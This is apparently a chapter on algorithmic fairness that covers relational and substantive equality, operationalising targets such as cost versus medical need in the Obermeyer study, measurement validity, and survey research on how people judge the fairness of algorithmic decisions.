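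Kong argues, following Anderson, that esteem and standing exist between people, so nobody can divide them up and distribute them. Kong adds that equal respect matters because people are moral equals, and that moral equality is a relational principle. This second argument is weaker, because many distributive egalitarians also start from moral equality.

Suppose the software that labelled black people as gorillas had mislabelled white people the same way equally often. The label would still demean black people, because racists have long compared them to apes. Equal error rates therefore don't guarantee equal respect. Equalising them can still help, for example when facial recognition fails more often on black women's faces.

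Kong draws on the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that justice requires both redistribution and recognition, and that achieving one does not achieve the other. In one of Kong's cases, LGBTQ video makers sued YouTube, alleging that its software wrongly marked harmless videos as adult content because they contained words such as "gay" or "transgender". Compensation could replace the lost advertising income, but the software would still mark gay people's lives as indecent. Kong keeps both kinds of equality partly because people who rely on one principle tend to neglect the harms it explains less well. This practical reason leaves open whether a single theory could explain both.

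### Political equality

Simons and Frankel connect these ideas to democracy. They use "political equality" to mean that all citizens can take part in public life as equals, which requires more than a vote. They imagine a social network whose model shows people the job adverts they are most likely to click on. Women have tended to click on adverts for lower-paid jobs, so the model shows them more of these, and their new clicks strengthen the pattern. The engineers find that they can best narrow the gap by giving the model each user's gender, but their lawyers tell them that American law forbids this.

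Two principles behind discrimination law conflict here. Under anti-classification, nobody should use a protected characteristic to make a decision. Under anti-subordination, the law should break down the power of some groups over others, which may require considering such a characteristic. Simons and Frankel would put anti-subordination first where an inequality threatens people's ability to act as equal citizens. This would justify the network helping women but not men. Simons and Frankel would also regulate a mortgage lender more strictly than a website that recommends furniture.

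It is hard to show that an inequality has political effects. Simons and Frankel suggest that worse job adverts could plausibly contribute to lower turnout and less influence over local decisions, but they don't measure these effects. Their test may also be too narrow. They say that refusing wedding cakes to gay couples is wrong but doesn't obviously threaten political equality. Anderson, however, counts shops among the institutions in which citizens must be able to take part as equals, and regards people who face discrimination there as second-class citizens even if they have full political rights.

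### Does Green escape the impossibility result?

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) contrasts formal algorithmic fairness, which concerns a single decision, with substantive algorithmic fairness, which also covers the inequalities that precede the decision and the harm that follows it. Perfect predictions of reoffending would satisfy both calibration and equalized odds. But a court that jailed everyone predicted to reoffend would still jail a larger share of black defendants than of white defendants, because discrimination has left more of them in conditions that lead to crime.

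Green claims that reformers can escape the conflict between fairness criteria by changing the conditions before a decision or its consequences. Better education, welfare and housing can bring the groups' base rates closer together before the decision. Courts can also make less depend on the score by jailing fewer people or offering support to those at high risk.

The first strategy relies on the theorems' exception for equal base rates, and even partly closing the gap in base rates would help. If social reforms lowered black defendants' base rate in ProPublica's data from 51% to 45%, the unavoidable imbalance in false positive rates implied by Chouldechova's formula would shrink from 1.6 times to about 1.3 times.

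The second strategy leaves the arithmetic unchanged. Suppose the court that jails everyone with a medium or high COMPAS score stops jailing people on minor charges, and this cuts the number of people jailed needlessly by three quarters for each race. The false positive rates fall to 11% for black and 6% for white defendants. Black defendants are still almost twice as likely to be jailed needlessly, but far fewer people of either race are harmed this way.

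Both strategies are worthwhile, but "escape" is too strong a word for them, because a judge has to decide about a defendant today, before schools can be improved. Green nearly admits that the word is too strong, writing that without the surrounding injustices the problem would not arise "or, at least, would not be so concerning".

### Closing the wrong gap

Green starts from existing hierarchies, an approach many philosophers would call non-ideal theory. Non-ideal theorists start from an actual complaint, look for its causes, and treat ideals as hypotheses about what might help, whereas ideal theorists first describe a perfectly just society and then judge the actual one by it. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that most research on algorithmic fairness is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers decide which rates would be equal in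 a fair world, measure the gap, and adjust a model until the gap closes.

Making an algorithm accept men and women at the same rate without using gender directly can hurt the women it should help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment that did this with data on applications to a graduate programme in computer science. To equalise the rates, the algorithm favoured applicants whose other traits made them look more likely to be women. This helped people in fields that already attracted many women, such as human-computer interaction, and hurt people in male-dominated fields such as machine learning, including the women. If a university used this method, women would have a reason to avoid the fields that have too few of them.

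Similar gaps can also have different causes. At American universities, black students are underrepresented because of a history of discrimination. Asian students are overrepresented compared with white students, even though they have also faced a history of discrimination. A rule requiring equal rates treats both differences as faults to correct. A gap also does not show who should act. If bad schools caused it, an employer still needs to know how much of the remedy is its responsibility.

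Fazelpour and Lipton take the impossibility theorems to show that a lender, which controls only its own predictions, cannot make an unjust society match an ideal in every respect at once. The lender needs a reason beyond the ideal itself for choosing which gap to close.

Their argument works better against careless uses of ideals than against having ideals at all. Without some idea of equality, we couldn't say whether the shortage of women in machine learning is a problem or a difference in taste. Relational egalitarians disagree about method. Anderson looks to the aims of actual political movements, while Threet, in *Relational Egalitarianism and Emergent Social Inequalities*, begins with an ideal of relational equality.

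### What is a developer supposed to do?

Suppose the welfare office wants its fraud model by spring. Its programmer can test the model for equalized odds, but she has no test for whether she has ended domination, and she can't abolish poverty. Green acknowledges that there is no precise roadmap to substantive fairness. Simons and Frankel expect citizens to keep arguing about which inequalities threaten political equality.

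Green proposes that developers first ask whether the disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision would make it worse. If the answer to both is no, ordinary fairness methods are enough. Otherwise, the developer should look for reforms that would reduce the hierarchy, and only then ask whether an algorithm would help. Sometimes no algorithm would help, or the useful one is different from the one first considered. Several American states, for example, use software to help clear old criminal records.

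Kong's advice is closer to everyday engineering. Developers can involve affected people in making the data, as the Masakhane project did when more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries built translation data for African languages. Developers can also show users several possible answers, so that no single answer looks neutral.

Simons and Frankel would place the burden on organisations through "positive equality duties", which would require a company to compare alternative designs and take reasonable steps to reduce disparities. Large lenders and technology firms might have to give regulators an assessment of each major system, while a small firm would do a simpler review once a year. These duties would give a developer's employer a definite task without prescribing one formula. However, they need political support, which Colorado's yearly impact assessments lost.

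These replies answer only part of the objection. Two offices could consider Green's questions and reach opposite conclusions, and Green notes that supporters of formal fairness tend to answer no to both questions, even about bail. But a developer who uses a parity criterion also relies on a contested judgement, because someone had to choose the criterion and the groups to compare.

For the fraud model, the relational view has fairly definite implications. The office could monitor an account only when it has specific grounds for suspicion. It could tell the 190 honest claimants whom the model flags why an inspector is coming, and let them challenge a decision before their payments stop. The programmer can build much of this herself, but she can't make the tax authority examine people who have accountants as closely as the office examines claimants.

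## Turning a value into something a model can measure

Before she can train a model, the programmer has to choose something measurable to stand for fraud, because no database records who is cheating. The office's records list only the people inspectors have caught, and inspectors catch more people in the groups they watch most closely. Social scientists call choosing a measurable stand-in operationalisation. An organisation has to do this for every aim it delegates to software, including fairness.

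### From an aim to a trained model

American health systems run care-management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses, who get dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the aim is to give them to the patients who will benefit most. Getting from that aim to a working model takes four choices:

1. The target variable. Nobody can look up how much a patient would benefit, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The developer then picks an outcome to represent need, such as next year's medical costs.
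2. The label, which is the value of the target in each past patient's record. For costs it comes from insurance claims, so it depends on what doctors ordered and what insurers paid, although none of them meant to train a model.
3. The feature set. The developer decides which facts about a patient the model may use, and may leave out race.
4. The constraints. The hospital decides how many places it can afford and where to put the cutoff. It may also require the model to meet a fairness criterion.

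Managers or public officials have the best claim to choose the target, because the target expresses the programme's purpose. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, warns that they may leave the choice to engineers, who may then pick whatever is technically convenient. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, advises organisations to start by asking what information an ideal algorithm would provide.

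### Need and cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm for choosing these patients. By industry estimates, tools like it score about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers had a large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients. Unusually for outsiders, they also knew the algorithm's inputs, scores and target.

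The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs the following year. It did not use race as a feature. The hospital automatically selected everyone in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

The scores were well calibrated as predictions of cost for both races. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

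Both results hold because black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes to black patients. Whatever the causes, an accurate prediction of cost necessarily understated black patients' needs. A fairness constraint based on cost would have helped little, because the cost predictions were already well calibrated for both black and white patients.

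To measure the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the automatic cutoff with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows the size of the disparity, but a new label alone would not achieve as much, because the swaps used patients' race and actual illnesses, which the model didn't have.

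The researchers tested new labels separately by training three models in the same way, again without race, and looking at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
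| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Replacing total costs with chronic conditions as the label nearly doubled the share of black patients. Each of the three labels was a defensible measure of who would benefit.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health.

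The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the problem. It found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed the label to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They then began working together on a version for general use.

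### Features and benefits

The right features also depend on the label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that adding information can make a model worse when the label is a proxy for something else. Developers often give a model every fact they have because they assume more information can't hurt. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again, so including the neighbourhood improves a prediction of arrest. But it takes fewer offences to build up the same record there, so that person has probably committed fewer crimes. If the real aim is to predict crime, including the neighbourhood raises that person's score when it should lower it.

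The researchers tried this idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data. One model predicted costs from 150 facts, and another used only the 128 that described patients' current health, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the following year, and it selected more black patients. Nobody can run the same check in criminal justice because no dataset records every crime, so a developer has to assume how neighbourhood and crime are related.

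Even with a better label for need, the hospital still assumes that the neediest patients will benefit most. Narayanan gives the example of a college that predicts which students will drop out. One student is struggling with the work, and another plans to leave to run an investor-funded start-up. Both may have the same accurate score, but academic counselling will help only the first. Likewise, a very sick patient may gain less from an extra nurse than a healthier one who keeps forgetting her medication.

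Later surveys suggest that many hospitals don't look for such problems. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues found that about two-thirds of American hospitals use predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025). The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) adds that 79% use models to pick high-risk outpatients for follow-up, and hospitals evaluate these models less often than clinical ones. Even a hospital that tests for bias will miss the problem if it compares predictions only with costs.

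### Does the measure capture the concept?

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms attributed to biased software come from mismatches like the one between need and cost. They borrow a set of tests from psychology, education and political science, where researchers have long had to measure constructs, which are things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or ideology.

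A measure should first be reliable, meaning it gives the same answer when what it measures hasn't changed. Britain's Universal Credit benefit measured income unreliably because it added up a claimant's wages over a month that began when she applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits, although her salary had not changed.

A measure can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, so Jacobs and Wallach also list seven aspects of validity. The table applies them to cost as a measure of need.

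| Aspect of validity | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes. Sick people usually need expensive care. |
| Content | Does it cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No. Costs also depend on access to care. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other good measures? | Partly. Costs rise with illness, but are lower for equally ill black patients. |
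| Discriminant | Does it pick up a different construct by mistake? | Yes. It partly measures how easily people get care. |
| Predictive | Does it predict other things related to the construct? | Unevenly. Equal scores go with unequal health. |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know? | Not always. People who can't reach a doctor look healthy. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Sicker black patients lose places to healthier white ones. |

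These tests need care because the problem becomes clear only when one compares patients by how ill they were. Jacobs and Wallach treat the low share of black patients among those selected, 18%, as a warning sign in itself, but black patients made up only 12% of the sample, so they were overrepresented.

The tests are still useful, because they prompt a developer to look for problems before anyone is harmed. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) applies the same approach to software that uses past salary to measure an employee's quality. Asking what else affects a salary would quickly raise the issue of unequal pay.

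### Testing a fairness metric

A measure of fairness is harder to test than a measure of medical need. Researchers could check whether health care costs reflected need by comparing them with blood tests, which a hospital and its critics both accept as evidence of illness. There is no comparable evidence for fairness, so Jacobs and Wallach ask anyone who proposes a metric to state which conception of fairness it represents.

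COMPAS failed the standard of equal false positive rates in ProPublica's analysis. One conception of fairness behind that standard is that innocent people of one race should not be wrongly suspected more often than innocent people of another. Content validity requires the metric to capture that idea fully. It falls short here because COMPAS's developers defined reoffending as a new arrest, and people can be arrested without having committed a crime or commit one without being arrested.

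Suppose 1,000 black defendants commit no further crimes and the tool marks 300 of them as risky, a false positive rate of 30%. The police then wrongly arrest 100 of the 1,000, including 60 of those marked risky. All 100 appear in the data as reoffenders. That leaves 240 false positives among the 900 people recorded as not reoffending, or 27%, so the tool looks less harsh because the police arrested innocent people. The rate also doesn't measure how much each mistake harms a defendant, or whether he had a chance to answer the evidence.

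Consequential validity concerns what people do with the metric. A developer may equalise the rates by levelling down, as the lending example showed. Jacobs and Wallach also worry that organisations will adopt a system without scrutiny once it is labelled "fair". Their worry seems justified in hiring. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool, Retorio, gave a candidate a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background, yet a tool like that could still select men and women at identical rates.

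Jacobs and Wallach conclude that ProPublica and Northpointe were really arguing about values, and that putting the argument in mathematical terms made it harder for defendants to join in. They seem right about the core of the dispute, because even with a perfect record of every crime, different base rates would have forced a choice between the two sides' criteria. The validity tests can show that a metric represents its conception of fairness badly, but a court would still have to choose which conception to adopt.

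### One word in several disciplines

People who work on these systems often don't notice that they are using different conceptions. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, surveyed how several disciplines use the word:

- Lawyers use it for protection against discrimination, and also for due process, which lets a person see the evidence, respond to it and have mistakes corrected.
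- Philosophers use it for what is morally right, or for a just way of arranging a whole society.
- Social scientists look at institutions and power, and many treat race as a product of these rather than as an attribute that one could delete from a table.
- Computer scientists and mathematicians define it for a particular task. It may mean equal error rates, or cutting a cake so that nobody prefers another person's slice.

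Even the word "algorithm" causes confusion. Computer scientists use it to mean a precise procedure that turns inputs into outputs, while many social scientists use it to mean the whole process, including the people who build the software and act on its results. One person can therefore call an algorithm fair and another call it unfair without contradicting each other.

In the COMPAS debate, legislators wanted risk scores because they hoped software would be less biased than judges, while a defendant would care most about whether the decision in his own case was right and whether he could challenge it. Mulligan and colleagues also cite Angèle Christin's fieldwork, which found that probation officers changed their inputs until a risk tool gave the score they thought a defendant deserved, a practice that studying the formula would never reveal.

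In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues named this kind of abstraction error the framing trap. As Narayanan describes it, engineers set aside the organisation around a model so that they can work on a tidy technical problem. Kentucky's experience with risk scores for bail shows what they can miss. The scores helped white defendants more than black ones, largely because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. An engineer could have equalised any rate in the scores without affecting that difference between counties.

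Mulligan and colleagues offer a list of questions to help people find out where they disagree. The questions include what fairness is for, whom it protects, and where the system begins and ends. They want people to be able to collaborate without reaching consensus. That aim is realistic, since ProPublica and Northpointe could have answered every question clearly and still disagreed.

### Must the goal come first?

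So far, the advice has been to decide what matters and then find a good measure of it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that people can work in that order. In a 1959 paper on "muddling through", which Narayanan discusses at length, he argued that public administrators compare a few specific policies and choose one, rather than first agreeing on values and then looking for the best means. They may all support the policy without sharing an objective.

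Lindblom thought this was unavoidable, because how much people value one thing over another depends on what they would have to give up. Someone who prefers liberty to security in one case may choose differently when keeping a little liberty means losing a great deal of security. A general ranking of the two leaves this out. People therefore find out how they weigh their values by choosing between actual policies, and they have no better way to describe those weights, even to themselves.

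Narayanan uses this argument to criticise predictive software, which needs an objective before it can learn anything. If officials can't supply a considered one, the most persistent party may get its way, or the engineers may decide. Narayanan gives the example of allocating organs for transplant, where many people want to save as many lives as possible but also care about whether some patients deserve an organ more than others. The move to algorithms has favoured saving the most lives, with little public awareness or debate.

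Forcing people to state an objective may also break up a useful compromise. One hospital manager may support a care programme because it saves money and another because it helps the sickest patients. They can agree on a list of patients more easily than on a formula.

A model needs an objective before training, but people can still deliberate afterwards. The hospital's managers could compare the three models in the earlier table and see that moving from total costs to chronic conditions captures less of the spending and more of the illness. They could then choose a model without first deciding how much weight to give spending and illness, much as Lindblom's administrators do. Narayanan similarly suggests that officials may have to work out their goals while building and evaluating models. However, the managers could compare only the labels that somebody had thought to try.

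The case for explicit objectives is that other people can inspect and dispute them. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the disparity to one choice because the algorithm had a definite target. They could then change that target and count how many patients the change affected. If doctors had chosen patients by instinct and quietly favoured those who already used a lot of care, nobody could have identified a specific rule to change. Narayanan also wants goals that the public can read, partly so that nobody can introduce values unnoticed.

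Outsiders can dispute an objective written in code only if they can see it, and companies usually keep such details private. The hospital was using its cost-based scores by 2013, but the study that exposed the problem did not appear until 2019.

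## How people judge the fairness of algorithms

Even when a company publishes its objective, people may disagree about whether it is fair. Since the late 2010s, researchers have run experiments on what the public thinks. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies with more than 25,000 responses. Eleven concerned criminal justice, and 23 took place in the United States. Almost all the data came from Western democracies, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

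### Three early studies

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2019), Saxena, Huang and colleagues asked 200 Americans on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine a loan officer with $50,000 to lend and two applicants. Participants knew only how likely each applicant was to repay. They rated the fairness of giving all the money to the stronger applicant, splitting it equally, or dividing it in proportion to the repayment rates.

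| Repayment rates | Proportional split | How participants rated the proportional split |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 and $23,810 | Fairer than both alternatives |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 and $18,182 | Fairer than both alternatives |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 | Fairer than an equal split, but not clearly fairer than all to the stronger |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 and $8,333 | Fairer than an equal split, but not clearly fairer than all to the stronger |

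The researchers call the proportional split "calibrated fairness", which differs from calibration within groups. The proportional split always falls between the other two options, so some participants may have liked it as a compromise. It is also an odd way to lend, since it gives $5,000 to someone with a 10% chance of repaying.

Another 1,800 people saw the same choices and also learned each applicant's race. They still favoured the proportional split. When the applicants' rates were 70% and 40%, participants thought an equal split was fairer than giving everything to the stronger applicant, but only when the stronger applicant was white. Saxena and colleagues interpret their results as support for affirmative action.

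Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, expected people to care most about errors. They showed participants the race, sex and true outcome of ten imaginary defendants or patients, along with the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants judged which algorithm was more discriminatory, and did this up to 20 times. Software selected each new pair of algorithms to narrow down which of four fairness criteria best matched a participant's choices.

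Statistical parity matched the judgments of 80 of the 100 people who assessed predictions of crime and 73 of the 100 who assessed predictions of skin cancer. Equal accuracy and equal false negative rates matched almost nobody's judgments. These experiments tested four criteria but left out equal false positive rates, which were central to ProPublica's case against COMPAS. The researchers included that criterion in a further experiment without statistical parity, but could not confidently match most participants to any criterion.

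One participant explained a choice by writing that the algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend". This pattern is easy to see in a picture of ten people, but comparing error rates takes some arithmetic. The researchers therefore tested a version that did the arithmetic for participants, with 20 participants for each scenario. Statistical parity still matched the choices of 17 of 20 in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario, so the support is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

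Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed eight social-work students and four parents about software that flags children at high risk of abuse. They used diagrams to explain three fairness criteria and asked whether a fair algorithm should meet each one for five traits, including the child's age and the family's race. Participants supported equalized odds in 67% of cases, statistical parity in 43%, and leaving the trait out of the model in 42%.

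The study had only 12 participants, so 67% means eight people, and the participants' reasons are more useful than the percentages. Only three wanted the software to flag children of different ages at the same rate, and several pointed out that younger children are at greater risk. Most wanted accuracy to be high and equal across groups, but they generally opposed levelling down, which means making predictions worse for one group to match another.

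### Why the answers differ

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different questions. The first loan experiment had no groups, so participants could not express a view about equality between them. Srivastava and her co-authors showed only pairs of equally accurate algorithms, so nobody could choose one for its accuracy. They also asked which algorithm was more "discriminatory", a word that draws attention to groups, while participants in the loan experiment judged what was fair.

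People can also understand the same question differently. Some of Cheng and colleagues' interviewees thought the question was whether statistical parity was enough to make an algorithm fair. Others thought it was whether fairness requires parity, or whether somebody should force the algorithm to meet it. A person who would welcome equal rates but not impose them could therefore answer either yes or no.

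How people weigh accuracy against equality also depends on the stakes. In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues offered participants three algorithms. One was 89% accurate for women and 99% for men, another 90% and 92%, and the last 86% for both. Choosing the last means accepting levelling down, because it is less accurate for both sexes than either alternative. Participants cared more about accuracy and less about equality when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu.

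People's judgements may also depend on what they think caused a gap between groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 85 people for *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, recruiting them partly through a university computing department and data-science groups. In one question, a cancer model trained only on patients of race A was 88% accurate, and one trained only on patients of race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three combined models. The first was 88% accurate for both races, the second was 83% accurate for both, and the third was 88% accurate for A and 78% for B.

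Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate, or when they did not know how accurate the models were. When they saw a gap in accuracy, they tended to think keeping it was fairer. This is puzzling, because a model that is 88% accurate for both races helps B without harming A. Perhaps participants doubted that such a model was possible. Tong and colleagues report that people accept a gap more readily if they think one group's cases are harder to predict, and less readily if they blame poor data collection. But they also report that people were especially willing to keep gaps that matched a shortage of data, which is hard to reconcile with the finding about poor data collection.

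Averages can also hide differences in what people want. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) grouped participants in a study of job-matching software into five clusters by the measures they preferred. Two clusters had no particular preference for any fairness measure, and only one tended to prioritize similar selection rates.

### Fair, affirmative and discriminatory algorithms

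Most of these studies compare ways of treating groups alike. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, also asked about algorithms that deliberately favour some groups. In one experiment, 598 Americans read about software that recommends job applicants for interviews. In another, 595 read about software that recommends defendants for release on bail. Each participant read one of four descriptions:

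- The fair algorithm was equally likely to recommend people with similar qualifications or criminal records, whatever their group.
- The affirmative algorithm was more likely to recommend people from historically marginalised groups than similar people from other groups.
- The discriminatory algorithm was more likely to recommend people from historically privileged groups.
- The control description gave no information about groups.

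The descriptions did not name any group or use the words "affirmative" and "discriminatory". Participants rated the algorithm's fairness from 0 to 6. They also rated its objectivity and how much they trusted and supported it.

In hiring, participants rated the fair algorithm 1.2 points higher for fairness than the affirmative one, and the affirmative one 0.9 points higher than the discriminatory one. For bail, they rated the affirmative algorithm about as badly as the discriminatory one. The researchers suggest that people may accept priority for some groups more easily when candidates compete for a job than when a court judges each defendant separately.

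In the hiring experiment, liberals and conservatives agreed about the fair algorithm, but more liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more and thought worse of the discriminatory one. Lima and colleagues conclude that liberals viewed the affirmative algorithm as favourably as the fair one, while conservatives thought it as unfair as the discriminatory one. However, for the affirmative algorithm, they report a significant political trend only in trust and support, not in ratings of fairness.

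In the bail experiment, politics made no significant difference to views of the affirmative algorithm, but race did. Participants who were not white considered it fairer than white participants did, and favoured it as much as they did the fair algorithm. There was no such racial difference in the hiring experiment, and men's ratings did not differ significantly from other participants' in either experiment.

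Some participants first read two paragraphs about how employers or courts have long discriminated against marginalised groups, but this had no significant effect on their ratings.

Lima and colleagues also asked participants which groups they considered historically marginalised. About 82% mentioned racial minorities, 23% women or men, 16% people on low incomes and 13% LGBTQ people. Liberals were more likely to mention several of these groups. In the bail experiment, white participants were less likely to mention racial minorities. The researchers think these differences help explain the dispute, since someone who sees nobody as marginalised will see an affirmative algorithm as favouritism.

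This is plausible, but the experiments show only that the two beliefs are correlated. Since most participants mentioned racial minorities, many of those who disliked the affirmative algorithm probably recognised a disadvantaged group and still objected to favouring that group.

Participants broadly supported the fair algorithm. The software company's hiring model fits the description of that algorithm, because men and women with the same experience have the same chance of an interview. But participants were not told that such a model might interview 60% of men and 30% of women, so it is unclear whether they would still support it knowing this.

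### Beyond the numbers

People also care about how a decision is made. Starke and colleagues borrow from research on fairness at work, which distinguishes between outcomes, procedures, explanations and personal treatment. Researchers do not always use these terms in the same way. Some computer scientists judge procedural fairness by which facts a model uses, while social scientists also ask whether decisions are consistent and whether anyone can reverse them.

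Participants in the child-welfare interviews disagreed about which facts were relevant. One would let the software use any factor that research had linked to abuse. Another feared that using race would bring systemic racism into the software, while a third thought it could help correct racial bias.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI expertise to check a credit model by deciding which groups to compare, how to compare them and how large a gap to allow. The participants considered many traits that the law does not protect, and set stricter limits than experts usually do. Some preferred to design their own measures. Luo and Ghanta (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked people to start by describing fairness in their own words, and the resulting criteria covered procedures as well as outcomes.

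Some people would rather not have a machine decide. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys by Mengchen Dong and colleagues, with more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose whether officials or an AI system should decide a benefit claim. The officials would take, for example, eight weeks, while the AI system would be faster but have a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting the claim.

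Many people would accept slightly less accuracy for a quicker decision by an AI, but benefit recipients were significantly more reluctant. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Many British participants would still have preferred a human if the AI had been just as fast and accurate, so equalising error rates would not satisfy them.

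Telling survey participants that they could appeal to a human increased their trust only slightly. This is discouraging for a welfare office that hopes to gain claimants' trust by letting them challenge its fraud model. But the appeal was hypothetical, and claimants might respond differently to a real appeals process that had restored somebody's payments.

### Outrage at people and machines

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight main studies. In one, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women. Half read that a human resources specialist had given women lower ratings, and half that an algorithm had. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 at the specialist's actions and 61 at the algorithm's.

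Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, with an average rating of 59 compared with 75 for the human. This gap statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. One reason for caution is that the researchers recruited more participants after finding no significant difference in outrage among the first 240. However, they found the same effect in five further experiments, one with about 1,500 British participants.

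Companies do not necessarily escape blame by using algorithms. In another study, before participants learned of any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm (24) than at one that used a person (11). Learning about discrimination raised outrage less when an algorithm was responsible, but the final levels, 65 and 60, did not differ significantly. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm, rather than a person, improved gender equality. In a study of legal responsibility, though, people were less likely to hold a company liable for discrimination by an algorithm than by a person.

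Among 155 Norwegian technology workers, the difference in outrage was largest for those who considered themselves most knowledgeable about AI.

Some of the evidence conflicts, and it isn't clear why. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies in which 1,252 participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people blamed an AI system's developer and user more when the system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, but did not blame the system itself more.

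People may also be more forgiving of machines when a decision affects them personally. *For Me or Against Me?* found that people thought an unfavourable decision about themselves was fairer when AI made it than when a human did. Those decisions might or might not have involved discrimination.

The participants who were less outraged at algorithms seem to hold a view similar to that of philosophers who think discrimination is wrong because it comes from ill will. This view could make discrimination harder to detect, because people who assume a formula is impartial may not ask for the figures that would reveal it.

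### What can a survey settle?

Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate criterion in a given setting is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness there. That gives popular opinion too much authority. Majorities have supported segregation, which would have been unjust even if everyone had approved of it. If most people thought Hedden's coin predictor unfair, he could still ask them to justify that judgment.

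Surveys can test claims about what people believe. For example, anyone who claims that people ordinarily understand fairness as equal error rates has to explain why so few participants in the crime and cancer experiments made choices consistent with that view. Surveys can also show whether a dispute is partly about facts, such as who is disadvantaged or why a model works better for one group.

People's judgements of fairness are weaker evidence if they misunderstood what they were asked. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) tested 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers on a tool for checking hiring software. Participants' ratings of their own understanding of the fairness measures were only weakly related to their performance, and the employees rated themselves no more accurately than the job seekers did. Only the time they spent on the task predicted whether they correctly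 identified the group the software was biased against. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) similarly distinguishes judgements based on careful thought from those based on superficial cues.

It also matters whose opinions researchers count. Suppose 60% of people who don't receive benefits approve of an AI system for deciding claims, but only 30% of recipients do. If recipients are a fifth of the population, 54% of the public approves, even though 70% of recipients, whose claims the system would decide, do not. Surveys can measure this split, but they can't determine how much extra weight the recipients' objections deserve.

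## How language models interpret fairness

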